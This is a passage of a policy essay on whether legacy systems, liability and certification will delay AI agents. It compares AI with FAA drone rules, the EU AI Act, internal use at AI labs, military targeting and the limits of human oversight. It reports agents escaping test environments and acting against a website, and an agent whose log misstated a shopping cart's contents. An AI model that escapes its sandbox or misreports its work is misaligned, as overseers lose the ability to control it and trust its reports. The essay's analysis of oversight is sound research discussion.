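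For most of the listed uses, the provider checks its own work and signs a declaration of conformity without an outside inspector, much as a drone manufacturer would under Part 108. The Act also requires a new assessment when an update substantially changes the system, unless the provider described the change in advance and included it in the original assessment. This exception should work for planned adjustments, such as retraining on newer data, but is less likely to work when a provider replaces the underlying model with one whose abilities nobody predicted.

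The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to the listed uses, and a year later to AI inside regulated products such as lifts. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a postponement, and Parliament and the member states' governments then backed new dates of 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for the products.

### Approval depends on the use

One general-purpose model could do all of these jobs. The insurer's agent needs nobody's approval to cancel a car policy and refund $800. If the insurer used the same model to price life insurance in Europe, it would come under the high-risk rules. A clinic that let the model prescribe in Utah would need the state's permission, and a company that let it fly a parcel across Dallas would need the FAA's. The developer might have released it to all of them on the same day. (The Commission has separate powers over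 general-purpose models themselves.)

Most office work has no regulator like the FAA that must certify software before it schedules meetings, writes marketing copy, reconciles invoices or edits a company's code. The claim that certification delays agents is therefore well supported for medicine, aviation and driving, but poorly supported for the desk jobs where companies are adopting agents fastest.

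Even in licensed professions, licensing rules often cover less AI use than they appear to. A chatbot needs no licence to give a doctor a second opinion, because the doctor signs the prescription under their own. Medical device regulators look largely at what a manufacturer says its product is for, so a developer that makes no medical claims can stay outside their rules while physicians use its product every day. Certification delays the point at which AI can prescribe without a doctor's signature, but by then the doctor, like the insurer's clerk, may be approving nearly everything it recommends.

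### Faster approval

AI may also shorten the wait for approval. Besides using AI on Part 107 waivers, the FAA plans to use it in safety analysis and to concentrate its staff on complex and higher-risk flights. It has not said how much time AI saves on waivers. If a reviewer spends six hours reading an application and finding similar cases, and four hours judging it, an AI that cut the reading and searching by 80 percent would reduce the total from 10 hours to 5.2. The same staff could then handle nearly twice as many applications.

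The FAA may need to use AI to review applications. Part 108 would still require FAA approval for each area where a company flies. DLA Piper (2025) quotes a coalition of operators who objected that this "effectively becomes another waiver system". According to Flying, only about 240 operators had BVLOS permission in mid-2025, and the rule could enable thousands more. If 3,000 operators each applied for ten areas, the FAA would have 30,000 applications to review, more than all the BVLOS approvals it gave in 2023. Applicants can use AI too, which will probably increase the number of applications by making them easier to prepare. If an applicant and the FAA used the same model, it might also miss the same hazard in both the application and the review.

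Some evidence takes time to collect, and AI cannot do much to speed that up. Ten drones can log 150 flight hours by flying 15 hours each, but a motor that wears out after 100 hours would pass that test. Utah could reach its 500th patient sooner by enrolling more clinics, but a side effect that takes three months to appear would not show up any sooner.

Political pressure has had mixed results. According to Flying, the White House office that reviews regulations received a draft of Part 108 in late 2024 and returned it to the FAA unpublished when the administration changed. The office received a new draft in May 2025, and the President's order the next month probably helped to get it published. But Ryan reports that the same office still has the final rule, so pressure from the President has not led to a quick review even within the White House.

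Pressure on regulators may affect what they ask for more than how fast they work. The FAA now lists as a lesson learned that American investment in drones "thrives on less bureaucracy". However, the looser approach began before the order. CSIS traces the proposal to 70 recommendations from an advisory committee whose members included Amazon and Wing, two of the companies that wanted to fly drones.

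Delaying a rule has held back drones in the United States but not AI in Europe. American law forbids routine BVLOS flight until the FAA permits it, so most companies cannot fly this way routinely until Part 108 is finished. In Europe, a company can already use AI to screen job applicants, and postponing the high-risk duties lets it continue without meeting them. The Act also exempts most systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. This gives a company that wants to avoid the assessment a reason to deploy its system early.

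## Deployments that the delay does not reach

The FAA's rules delayed delivery companies for years because those companies obeyed them. But the FAA has no authority over a battlefield and little control over someone who buys a drone and flies it beside a runway. Both kinds of flight are more dangerous than delivering a parcel, so the argument's third premise, that the delay covers the riskiest deployments, already looks doubtful for drones.

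### Drones outside the civil rules

American forces were firing missiles from drones in Afghanistan in 2001, fifteen years before Part 107 let commercial operators such as roof inspectors fly without individual exemptions. The military needed the FAA's agreement to fly drones through ordinary airspace at home, but it did not need civil certification to use them in war.

The war in Ukraine shortened the lag further. *Building Defense Readiness* (Zoldi, 2025) summarises an industry panel whose members said Ukrainian forces started with improvised commercial drones and moved from prototype to operational use in months. The panel also complained that bureaucracy slowed similar work in the United States. Military procurement can evidently be slow in peacetime but speeds up when a country is fighting for survival, which is also when the weapons do the most harm.

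The delay did not reach consumer drones because their owners could ignore the rules. The FAA receives more than 100 reports of drones near airports each month, according to its *Drone Sightings Near Airports*. The four quarters to June 2026 had 1,757 reports in total. *FAA Data Shows Drone Sightings Near Airports Nearly Doubled in Second Quarter* (Magill, 2026) gives 601 reports for April to June 2026, up from 320 in the previous quarter. Most of that increase looks seasonal, because the same months of 2025 had 617. The figures don't suggest a long-term increase either, since the last quarter had 382 reports in 2019 and 304 in 2025.

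These figures are a poor measure of illegal flying. In June 2026 a United crew approaching Newark reported a possible drone, and the FAA found no evidence of an unauthorised one. Three days later a JetBlue pilot reported hitting a drone at about 3,000 feet near JFK, but inspectors found no damage to the aircraft. Some reported drones are flying legally, because operators can get automatic approval to fly in parts of the airspace around airports.

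Many illegal flights, however, probably go unreported. NASA, whose separate ASRS system collects voluntary safety reports from pilots and others, cautions that the system's reports of one common type of incident may cover over half of all cases or only a small fraction. The share of illegal drone flights that witnesses report is similarly uncertain. If half of the 1,757 sightings were real illegal flights, and witnesses reported one such flight in 50, there were about 44,000 illegal flights near airports that year. If a tenth were real and witnesses reported one in five, there were fewer than 900.

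The authorities can usually act only after an illegal flight has begun. In 2025 the FAA took action against the licences of eight remote pilots, including one whose drone had become entangled with a paraglider, but this penalty does not affect people who fly without a licence. Local police are normally the first to respond to a drone at an airport, yet GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2024) found that only four federal departments had express authority to use counter-drone equipment. Most local police had no clear legal power to bring down a drone flying without permission until December 2025, when Congress extended counter-drone powers to state and local police. By then, delivery companies had been applying for permission to fly drones beyond the pilot's sight for about a decade.

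### Which causes act on which AI deployments

The delay has similar gaps for AI. The table compares two deployments from earlier sections, the insurer's refund agent and Utah's prescribing system, with five others that at least one of the three causes of delay barely affects.

| Deployment | Old systems | Liability | Certification | What else slows it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer's refund agent | Some delay | Some delay | None needed | Managers' caution |
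| AI that prescribes medicines | Some delay | Some delay | Strong delay | Doctors' caution |
| Research inside an AI company | Little delay | Little delay | None needed | Human review, computing power |
| Personal agent | Little delay | Little delay, since users approve purchases | None needed | Websites' terms, computing costs |
| Staff using unapproved tools | Can encourage use | Falls mainly on the employer | Staff bypass it | Employers' blocks and monitoring |
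| Military targeting | Some delay | Very little delay | Only the armed forces' own approval | Procurement rules, the law of war |
| Criminals using open-weight models | Little delay | Criminals ignore it | Criminals ignore it | Computing costs, policing |

### Inside AI companies

Scott Alexander's point that AI laboratories can use a new model at once applies well to Anthropic. The company controls its own code, and its engineers can fix a faulty connection the same afternoon. No regulator has to approve the work, and if an agent breaks a training run, Anthropic bears most of the loss itself, so it faces little risk of being sued.

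The lag has been correspondingly short. Before Anthropic previewed its coding agent in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code added to the company's main code base. By May 2026, about 15 months later, the share was over 80 percent, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. In September it was over 90 percent, according to the company's stock-market filing. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) also reports that figure. By comparison, the FAA has now spent 16 months trying to turn its proposed BVLOS rule into a final one.

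The growth in code output overstates how much Anthropic's work has sped up. Its engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, October 2026). In the second quarter, when the figure was eight times, Anthropic said that even this was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined the company from the inside in October and found that it was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). That is a much smaller change than the code figures suggest, but it still means a year's progress in six months.

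Anthropic also estimates how much of its research and development Claude leads. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Soni, 2026) reports that the share was 26 percent in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. Claude "leads" work when it does most of it while a person gives high-level instructions and supervises (杨, *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现*). Anthropic based the estimate on ratings from its own models, so differences of a few percentage points mean little. Claude was not fully autonomous in any of the work measured, but an agent that does most of a project under general supervision fits the usual idea of an autonomous agent fairly well. The insurer's refund agent has not reached that level.

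The best reply is that AI companies have better controls than most of their customers. About 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's main internal platform in August. The company says it screened every action before the agent carried it out, and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. That is at least 21,000 blocked decisions in a month.

The blocking rate isn't an error rate, because some of the blocked actions may have been harmless and the screening may have let harmful ones through. To judge the controls, an outsider would need to know how many harmful actions the agents attempted in total. Agents have sometimes escaped test environments. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 report on agents that acted against Epoch's website during another organisation's evaluation.

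Screening also does little to delay deployment. It lets Anthropic run 30,000 agents without a person approving each step, so good controls probably speed up internal use. They may also make it safer, but that is a separate argument from the claim that obstacles will hold agents back.

Human attention is a more likely source of delay. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't check code as fast as Claude writes it. The company already has Claude review proposed changes as well, and calculated that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. If managers trust Claude's reviews, they can remove the bottleneck themselves, much as the insurer could stop checking every refund.

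AI companies could also agree to slow down. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that each company adopt common limits on its models and not cross a limit until it can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One measure would be pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. In response, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and discussed the measure's drawbacks. Pretraining loss does not depend on the second stage, in which models learn skills such as writing code, so a company could stay within a limit based on loss alone while its agents became much more capable.

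Inside AI companies, such limits would be a deliberate delay that somebody has to negotiate. The argument about old systems and liability was attractive partly because it seemed to show that a delay would happen without anyone negotiating it.

Outsiders would also have trouble checking whether a company kept to its limits. METR had extensive access to Anthropic's private data, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that, before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers, which is a reasonable concern. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

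### Personal agents

Suppose the customer who sold her car has a personal agent with access to her email. The agent could figure out that the insurer owes her $800 and write to ask for it. The insurer can't stop customers from requesting refunds this way, even if it spends a year deciding whether to let its own agent pay them.

OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives a similar example for Dots, the personal agents the company launched in September 2026. A Dot notices that a television the user bought is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. Dots can also sign in to websites with the user's stored passwords, according to *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026). They therefore need no special interface, even on a website built in 2005.

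Dots first required a subscription of at least $100 a month. On 2 December, OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). The expansion took less than three months.

More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts with Meta's rival agent, Muse, in about a month and a half, Mark Zuckerberg said in October, according to *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (CNA, October 2026). That is more than 200,000 a day, so Muse gained as many accounts every two days as there are commercial drones on the FAA's active registry. But many of those people may have used Muse only once, for something as simple as finding a restaurant, so the figure is better evidence of how quickly people can get an agent than of how much they let it do.

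Liability does little to slow the deployment of shopping agents. Users approve purchases, so someone whose agent orders the wrong sofa may find it hard to blame the developer, though approval protects users only as long as they read what they are approving. For most users, the possible loss is also small compared with the convenience.

Websites' terms of service are a stronger obstacle. Amazon can still close a customer's account after its defeats in court over Perplexity's shopping agent, and a bank could do the same. But a site can enforce a ban only if it can tell the agent from its user, and a shop that blocks agents may lose sales to one that accepts them. Terms of service will therefore probably delay agents more at banks and dominant platforms than at ordinary shops.

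Computing costs also delayed Dots at first. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Ortiz that the company had limited the first release partly because Dots needed so much computing. OpenAI then attributed the December expansion to greater efficiency. Because computing costs fell so quickly, they are unlikely to cause a lasting delay.

### Staff who use unapproved tools

Managers report that staff use AI tools without approval even at companies that run power grids and water supplies, which ought to be among the slowest to deploy AI because they have old equipment, strict regulators and a strong fear of accidents. For *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026) interviewed 32 managers at 27 Australian organisations in communications, energy and water between December 2025 and April 2026. Managers at 26 of the 27 organisations reported unapproved use, and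 one put the share of people using AI this way at "close to 80 or 90%".

The obstacles that delayed official AI also made unofficial AI more attractive. Some databases dated from the 1980s, and staff who could not get what they needed from them turned to outside AI tools. One manager described budgeting in five-year cycles, which made it hard to buy new technology in time, whereas an employee could open ChatGPT on a phone.

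However, the managers found no unapproved agents. Staff were using chatbots to draft reports, summarise regulations and help with code, and a person still read the answers and decided what to do with them. One manager said, "It's just chat". The delay had failed for chatbots but apparently held for agents, which supports the argument for delay. Managers also said that the most sensitive systems had strong access controls and that few people could reach them.

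Unapproved agents that managers knew about were probably rare. If managers at one in ten such organisations had known of one, a random sample of 27 would have had only a 6 percent chance of including none of those organisations. But the sample was not random. Managers also may not know what a technician runs on a laptop at home, and some administrators could install software without asking anyone.

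The interviews also ended five months before Dots appeared. In early 2026, employees who wanted an agent usually had to set one up. Now they can subscribe to one for $20 a month and give it access to their work email, unless their employer has blocked this. Employers may also get agents without asking for them. OpenAI turned Dots on by default in ChatGPT Enterprise, its product for large organisations, and managers in the Australian study had already complained that suppliers were switching on AI features nobody had assessed.

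Employers can limit unapproved AI use. The one organisation that reported none had blocked outside AI tools early. Others watched for staff uploading sensitive files, and one monitoring system raised over 1,300 alerts in a month. Many gave staff an approved tool such as Microsoft Copilot, which reduced unapproved use but did not end it. Some had turned off agent functions. These controls should work better against agents than against chat, because an agent needs access to the company's systems, whereas an employee can get around a block on chat by retyping a question into a phone.

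### Military use

Armies have plenty of old systems, and connecting an AI model to them takes work. But the other two causes of delay, liability and certification, hardly apply. People injured in an air strike can rarely sue the government that ordered it, and no civilian regulator certifies targeting software. The EU's AI Act, for example, exempts systems used only for military purposes.

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 is the most prominent recent case. American forces used Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the software company Palantir, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026). One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to press reports citing US officials, the causes were outdated intelligence, ignored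 warnings and excessive reliance on AI.

If the intelligence was wrong, a human analyst using the same information might have chosen the same target. If commanders ignored a warning that the building was a school, they were mainly at fault. Only the third explanation puts much of the blame on the use of AI, and even then the problem might have been how quickly officers approved targets. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

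Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, Outlook India, September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the school strike (*Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, The Next Web, June 2026).

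A rate of a thousand targets in a day, or one every 86 seconds, can't by itself show whether approval was a formality, because many people can review targets at once. If 50 teams shared the targets equally, each would have 72 minutes per target, and officers may have reviewed some of them weeks earlier. If approval was more than a formality, Maven was a tool for people who made the decisions, and the strikes are evidence of rapid military use of AI but not of autonomous agents.

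Military AI is subject to procurement rules and the law of war. Procurement rules slow new suppliers. Members of Zoldi's panel said that 80 percent of companies assessed against the Pentagon's new cybersecurity standard failed the first phase, mostly because of paperwork. But an established contractor probably faces much less delay when it adds a better model to a system already in use.

The law of war applies whatever software an army uses. Commanders must distinguish civilians from fighters and take feasible precautions to spare them, and military lawyers may advise on a strike beforehand. These duties are good reasons to go slowly, and a conscientious army would test its targeting system and refuse to use it where it performed badly. But the law gives no one outside the armed forces a power like the FAA's to stop commanders from using it. The army largely judges its own performance, and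 almost nine months after the war began the public still had no official account of Minab.

### Open-weight models and criminals

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers that make it work, so anyone with suitable computers can download and run it. The best of these models are some months behind the leading closed ones. Most users are probably not criminals, and American firms including Airbnb and DoorDash have adopted Chinese open-weight models, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026). But the developer can't recall a model that turns out to be dangerous, and can't see what people do with it.

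A company has more control over a model it runs itself, because it can close users' accounts. OpenAI said in October that it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns (*OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, The Record, October 2026). If the operators had downloaded an open-weight model instead, OpenAI would have had no accounts to close.

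Criminals also have little reason to worry about liability. A fraudster who already risks prison won't be deterred by a lawsuit and doesn't need an insurer to cover the fraud. A criminal only needs to find one weakness in an old company's procedures, rather than fit an agent into them.

Old systems may also help attackers. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, a security project, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model found more than 10,000 serious weaknesses in important software. Anthropic reports that repairing weaknesses fast enough then became harder than finding them. An insurer with a 1980s mainframe and few people who understand it will probably take longer than most to install a repair. The mainframe that delays the insurer's use of an agent could therefore also give an attacker's agent more time to break in.

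Computing costs are the best reason to expect some delay here. Suppose each attempt at a fraud costs $4 in computing, and one attempt in 1,000 brings in $3,000. The fraudster takes in an average of $3 per attempt and so loses $1. If the computing cost falls by 40 percent, to $2.40, the fraud becomes profitable. Customers' cost per task fell by 40 percent between Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, according to Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*. Opus is a closed model, and the cost of using open-weight models may change differently, but costs would have to stop falling for this obstacle to last.

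Cheaper computing also helps defenders, and criminals still have to move the money without getting caught. Policing, bank checks and better software may keep such crimes rare even when the AI is cheap. These defences do not depend on a deployment lag, because they have to work against people who are already using agents.

### Why average adoption figures can mislead

Official surveys of business AI usually count firms, so an AI company running 30,000 agents counts the same as a bakery that uses a chatbot to write its menu. If 999 firms waited ten years to deploy agents and one AI company did not wait at all, the average lag would be 9.99 years. That average would be accurate for firms like the bakery but would give almost no information about the company building the next model.

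Spending figures can also make companies' use of AI look smaller than it is. Business users of Claude who do not write code cost their employers less than $75 a month on average, according to Rijo, but 11,900 of Anthropic's customers spend more than $100,000. Much of the heavy use is in programming, where agents have spread fastest.

The average time to adoption is still useful for judging dangers that arise in ordinary deployments. The risk of wrong doses depends on how soon the typical hospital lets AI prescribe, and certification probably delays that by years. The Australian interviews are some reassurance about accidents at power stations. But the risks of AI escaping its developer's control, a mistaken air strike or automated fraud depend more on the earliest users, so the average is a poor guide to them.

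It is less certain how much of the risk lies with the earliest users. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Internal use may therefore have been fairly safe so far, but Anthropic was using the models before that question was settled, and no legacy system, insurer or regulator had made it wait.

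## Whether the delay becomes time for oversight

If a hospital waits six years before letting an AI system prescribe, the delay makes it safer only if somebody uses those years to learn how to supervise the system. The argument's fifth premise is that people will use the time this way. But they may build no oversight, or finish building it after the agents are already in use.

Net time for oversight is the deployment lag minus the time needed to build that oversight. If the result is positive, oversight is ready before routine use begins; otherwise, people use the technology without oversight for the length of the shortfall.

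### Three lags and one deadline

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a developer shows on 1 January 2027 that an agent can do a new kind of work. The developer starts using it that day, offices take 18 months to adopt it, and regulators take six years to certify it for medicine and aviation. Building oversight takes three years in every case.

| Deployment | Lag | Time to build oversight | Net time |
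|---|---|---|---|
| Certified uses | 6 years | 3 years | +3 years |
| Office work | 1.5 years | 3 years | −1.5 years |
| Inside AI companies | 0 | 3 years | −3 years |

Oversight is ready on 1 January 2030, three years before the first hospital needs it. By then, offices have used the agent without oversight for 18 months, and the developer has for three years.

Averaging the three results hides the gap at AI companies, which would use the newest agents for three years before anyone could properly supervise them. The simple average is minus six months, which suggests only a small shortfall. If 60 percent of the organisations are in certified fields, 30 percent are ordinary offices and 10 percent are AI companies, the weighted average is about plus one year, and a policymaker who saw only that figure would think there was time to spare.

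Finishing the oversight a year sooner improves all three results by a year, while another year of certification improves only the result that was already positive. If nobody begins work on oversight until two years after the demonstration, the results fall to +1, −3.5 and −5 years.

An AI company can probably put controls on its own agents within months, but external oversight would take longer because outsiders would need to get access to those controls and learn to judge them.

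### What the FAA did with the drone years

Remote ID, which the FAA calls a digital licence plate, is the clearest example of oversight the agency developed during the delay. A police officer who sees a drone over a crowded stadium should be able to read its number with a phone and look up the owner.

Three years after the FAA issued the Remote ID rule, drones were broadcasting their ID numbers, but most police had no quick way to find out who owned a given drone. In June 2024 GAO reported that the state, local and tribal forces it had contacted knew little about Remote ID or how to use it in an investigation. The FAA was developing an interface to connect the broadcast number to the owner's registration, and the Department of Homeland Security was developing an app that would use the interface. Neither agency had a plan or a date for releasing its part.

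The situation has improved since then. By January 2026 the FAA had built the interface and agreed terms for Homeland Security to use it, although the Justice Department had chosen not to take part. In March FAA staff showed police at a conference in Virginia how to use an app that displays registration data for nearby drones. GAO then closed its recommendation that the FAA help police use Remote ID. That was a lenient standard, because few of the roughly 18,000 US police agencies can have attended the conference. Homeland Security had expected to finish its own app by August 2025. GAO asked about it in January 2026 but had not received an answer when it last updated the entry.

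For commercial flights within the pilot's sight, the net time was roughly minus ten years. If the count starts in 2011, these flights became routine after about five years, but police got a practical way to identify the drones' owners only after about 15. The FAA had other means of oversight by 2016, such as testing remote pilots, so the flights were not unsupervised in the meantime. For flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), with the count starting in 2020, the net time is about zero so far. The police tools arrived before routine BVLOS flight mainly because the BVLOS rule was so late.

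Remote ID also does too little for large delivery fleets. Its signal reaches only nearby receivers, but a traffic system needs the live positions of all the drones in an area, sent over a network. The FAA expected industry to develop a networked version, but a group of commercial drone companies told GAO that companies were generally unwilling to build one alongside the broadcast version. When GAO asked for progress in May 2026, the FAA replied that the final BVLOS rule would show how to proceed. Networked tracking therefore depends on the same rule as the flights it should cover, so the delay has not given this form of oversight a head start.

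Drone waivers also produced a large amount of information, because each application describes a proposed flight and how the operator plans to keep it safe. In 2023 GAO found that the FAA had no consistent method for learning from its waivers or from its three pilot programmes. The FAA wrote a formal procedure in April 2024 that runs from collecting data to applying the lessons, but nearly two years later it was still not analysing the data from its waiver reviews. It studied only the lessons that applicants chose to submit through a web form, where they have little reason to report embarrassing mistakes.

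The FAA learned from some of its trials, such as the shared traffic system in North Texas. But it learned much less than it could have from the thousands of flights it approved one at a time.

Part of the reason was weak planning. GAO compared the FAA's planning documents with seven elements of a comprehensive strategy and found four partly present and three missing. The documents listed activities but not the goals those activities were meant to achieve. GAO's 2026 review and the Inspector General's 2014 audit found similar problems. Staff were also busy with waivers and the BVLOS rule, which shows how managing a long delay may take up the time of the people who could build oversight.

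### The privacy question

Privacy was the main reason FAA officials gave for the late draft of the small-drone rule in the early 2010s. The privacy problem is still unsolved, which suggests that delay does not reliably give regulators time to solve problems.

*Drones For Them But Not For Us* (Stanley, 2026), written for the American Civil Liberties Union, describes how much remains unsettled. Someone who finds a drone above their garden can learn its Remote ID number but not who operates it, because only the authorities can see the owner's name. They also can't tell whether its camera is recording, who will watch the video or how long the operator will keep it. Drone companies have pressed for temporary numbers that change with each flight, which would also prevent residents from knowing whether the same drone had returned. The FAA has said for years that it will offer these numbers.

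Car number plates don't show the public the owner's name either, so some of this secrecy is ordinary. But a drone's camera can film over a garden fence, which a car's usually can't. The ACLU campaigns for stricter privacy rules, and Stanley says little about the industry's reasons, but readers don't have to share those views to accept the account of what residents can find out.

Towns have limited power to fill the gap. The FAA's guidance suggests that a town could probably restrict low flights over a school or park to protect privacy, but that federal law would very likely override a citywide ban. Stanley reports that residents of College Station, Texas, fought Amazon's delivery service until the company closed it. They succeeded by complaining to Amazon, and a company with more at stake might have stayed.

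### What governments are building for AI

The six companies that signed a White House accord on AI in September 2026 have to act much sooner than the FAA usually did. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The accord had no deadlines at first. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government's AI task force began work in October and told AI companies to report incidents. On 3 December the task force announced dates it had agreed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX.

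By 31 December each company should have an internal team and an outside auditor to monitor model safety, and should announce how it will introduce technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls should, among other things, keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. Each company will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance by the end of January.

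The companies will therefore have had about three months to hire auditors, which is less time than two parts of the FAA took to divide up their responsibilities for drones. But hiring auditors is easier than completing the audits, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline to finish. The companies will choose the auditors, and the standards due in January are the companies' own internal ones. An auditor who finds a serious problem may be able to do little more than report it to the board.

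Even if the standards work from their first day, they will arrive late for use inside AI companies. Anthropic previewed its coding agent in February 2025, and minimum standards are due about two years after that. With no deployment lag inside these companies, the net time is at best about minus two years. Anthropic had its own controls during that period, but there were no agreed standards.

The European Union has stronger legal powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. The providers' duties had begun a year earlier, but the Commission could not enforce them until that date. The AI Act mainly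 covers models that companies put on the European market, and it makes exceptions for research and development. It is therefore much less clear how far the Commission could supervise a model that an American laboratory uses only for its own work.

Congress has passed nothing comparable. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three more ambitious proposals that were under discussion by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

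- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the testing.
- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act also relies on independent testers but sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with sponsors from both parties, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them.

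The SAFE AI Act is the most relevant to the argument about delay because it covers internal use. It would also let the government limit how fast a company's models gain capability and require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this could amount to a power to ban fully automated AI research.

However, most of the Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law. If Congress passed it in July 2027, which would be quick, they would begin in January 2029. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost as soon as the Act became law, but someone would first have to notice the emergency. Hashim and colleagues call the timetable the Act's biggest problem.

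A narrower bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, to track how far companies' AI systems develop their successors, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. Its sponsors were responding to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development. Many of these employees evidently do not expect old computers or cautious insurers to slow that development enough.

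### Whether people can supervise agents

Most of these plans assume that a person who looks at an agent's work can tell whether it has gone wrong. Research published in 2026 gives reasons to doubt this.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied people supervising Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system in which an agent uses a web browser. The person can edit the agent's plan or take over the browser, and must approve actions that the agent cannot undo. In the first study, 12 employees of a large technology company each supervised three tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In another task, the agent logged that it had put three items in a shopping cart. The participant read the log and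 believed it, but the cart contained only two.

The researchers chose tasks that sometimes caused errors, so agents in general don't fail this often. The failure of supervision is more worrying. Participants had the log, the screenshots and the live browser in front of them, but many found the log long and repetitive and missed small mistakes that changed the answer.

The researchers then designed a better display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 people found errors faster with it, by about two thirds of a standard deviation. Their accuracy hardly changed, but when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. With only 12 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate improvement in accuracy, and the effect on confidence is also uncertain. Listing assumptions still seems sensible, because an insurance clerk might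 skim past 20 correct steps in a refund but stop at the line "assumed the customer paid for the policy".

Professional programmers ought to be better at overseeing coding agents than most people. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers who used these agents regularly. Besides checking finished code, the developers restricted the agent beforehand, planned the work with it and sometimes watched it run. But they found agent-written code hard to review, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. This is risky if the tests miss important cases, and more so if the same agent wrote them. The researchers concluded that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same company as the researchers, so practices elsewhere may differ.

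Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue more pessimistically in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". Reviewers who approve one request after another stop reading them closely, and they gradually lose the skill to spot mistakes if they no longer do the underlying work. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial automation in 1983. As machines take over routine work, operators get less practice but still have to step in when something unusual happens.

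This is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from other kinds of automation or from self-reports. It also shares an author with the interview study, so the two are not fully independent. Nobody has yet tracked people who oversee agents for several years to measure how much skill they lose. But if the argument is even partly right, it weakens the case that slow deployment is safe. Offices often deploy agents slowly by having a person approve everything, and after three years of approving refunds, the insurer's clerk may be worse at catching errors than on the first day.

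Mitchell and colleagues suggest deliberate pauses before important approvals, training to recognise fatigue, rotating reviewers, and having reviewers keep doing some of the work themselves. The insurer could have its clerk settle one refund in 20 unaided, and could plant known mistakes among the other refunds. If the clerk caught 70 of 100 planted mistakes, the insurer could estimate that 18 of every 60 wrong refunds were getting through. Few organisations can now say how good their oversight is. These measures take some of the time the agent was supposed to save, so a firm under pressure to cut costs might not adopt them.

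### Agents that outgrow their oversight

The net-time calculation assumes that people will eventually deploy the same agent they designed the oversight for. That is unlikely if AI keeps improving during the delay.

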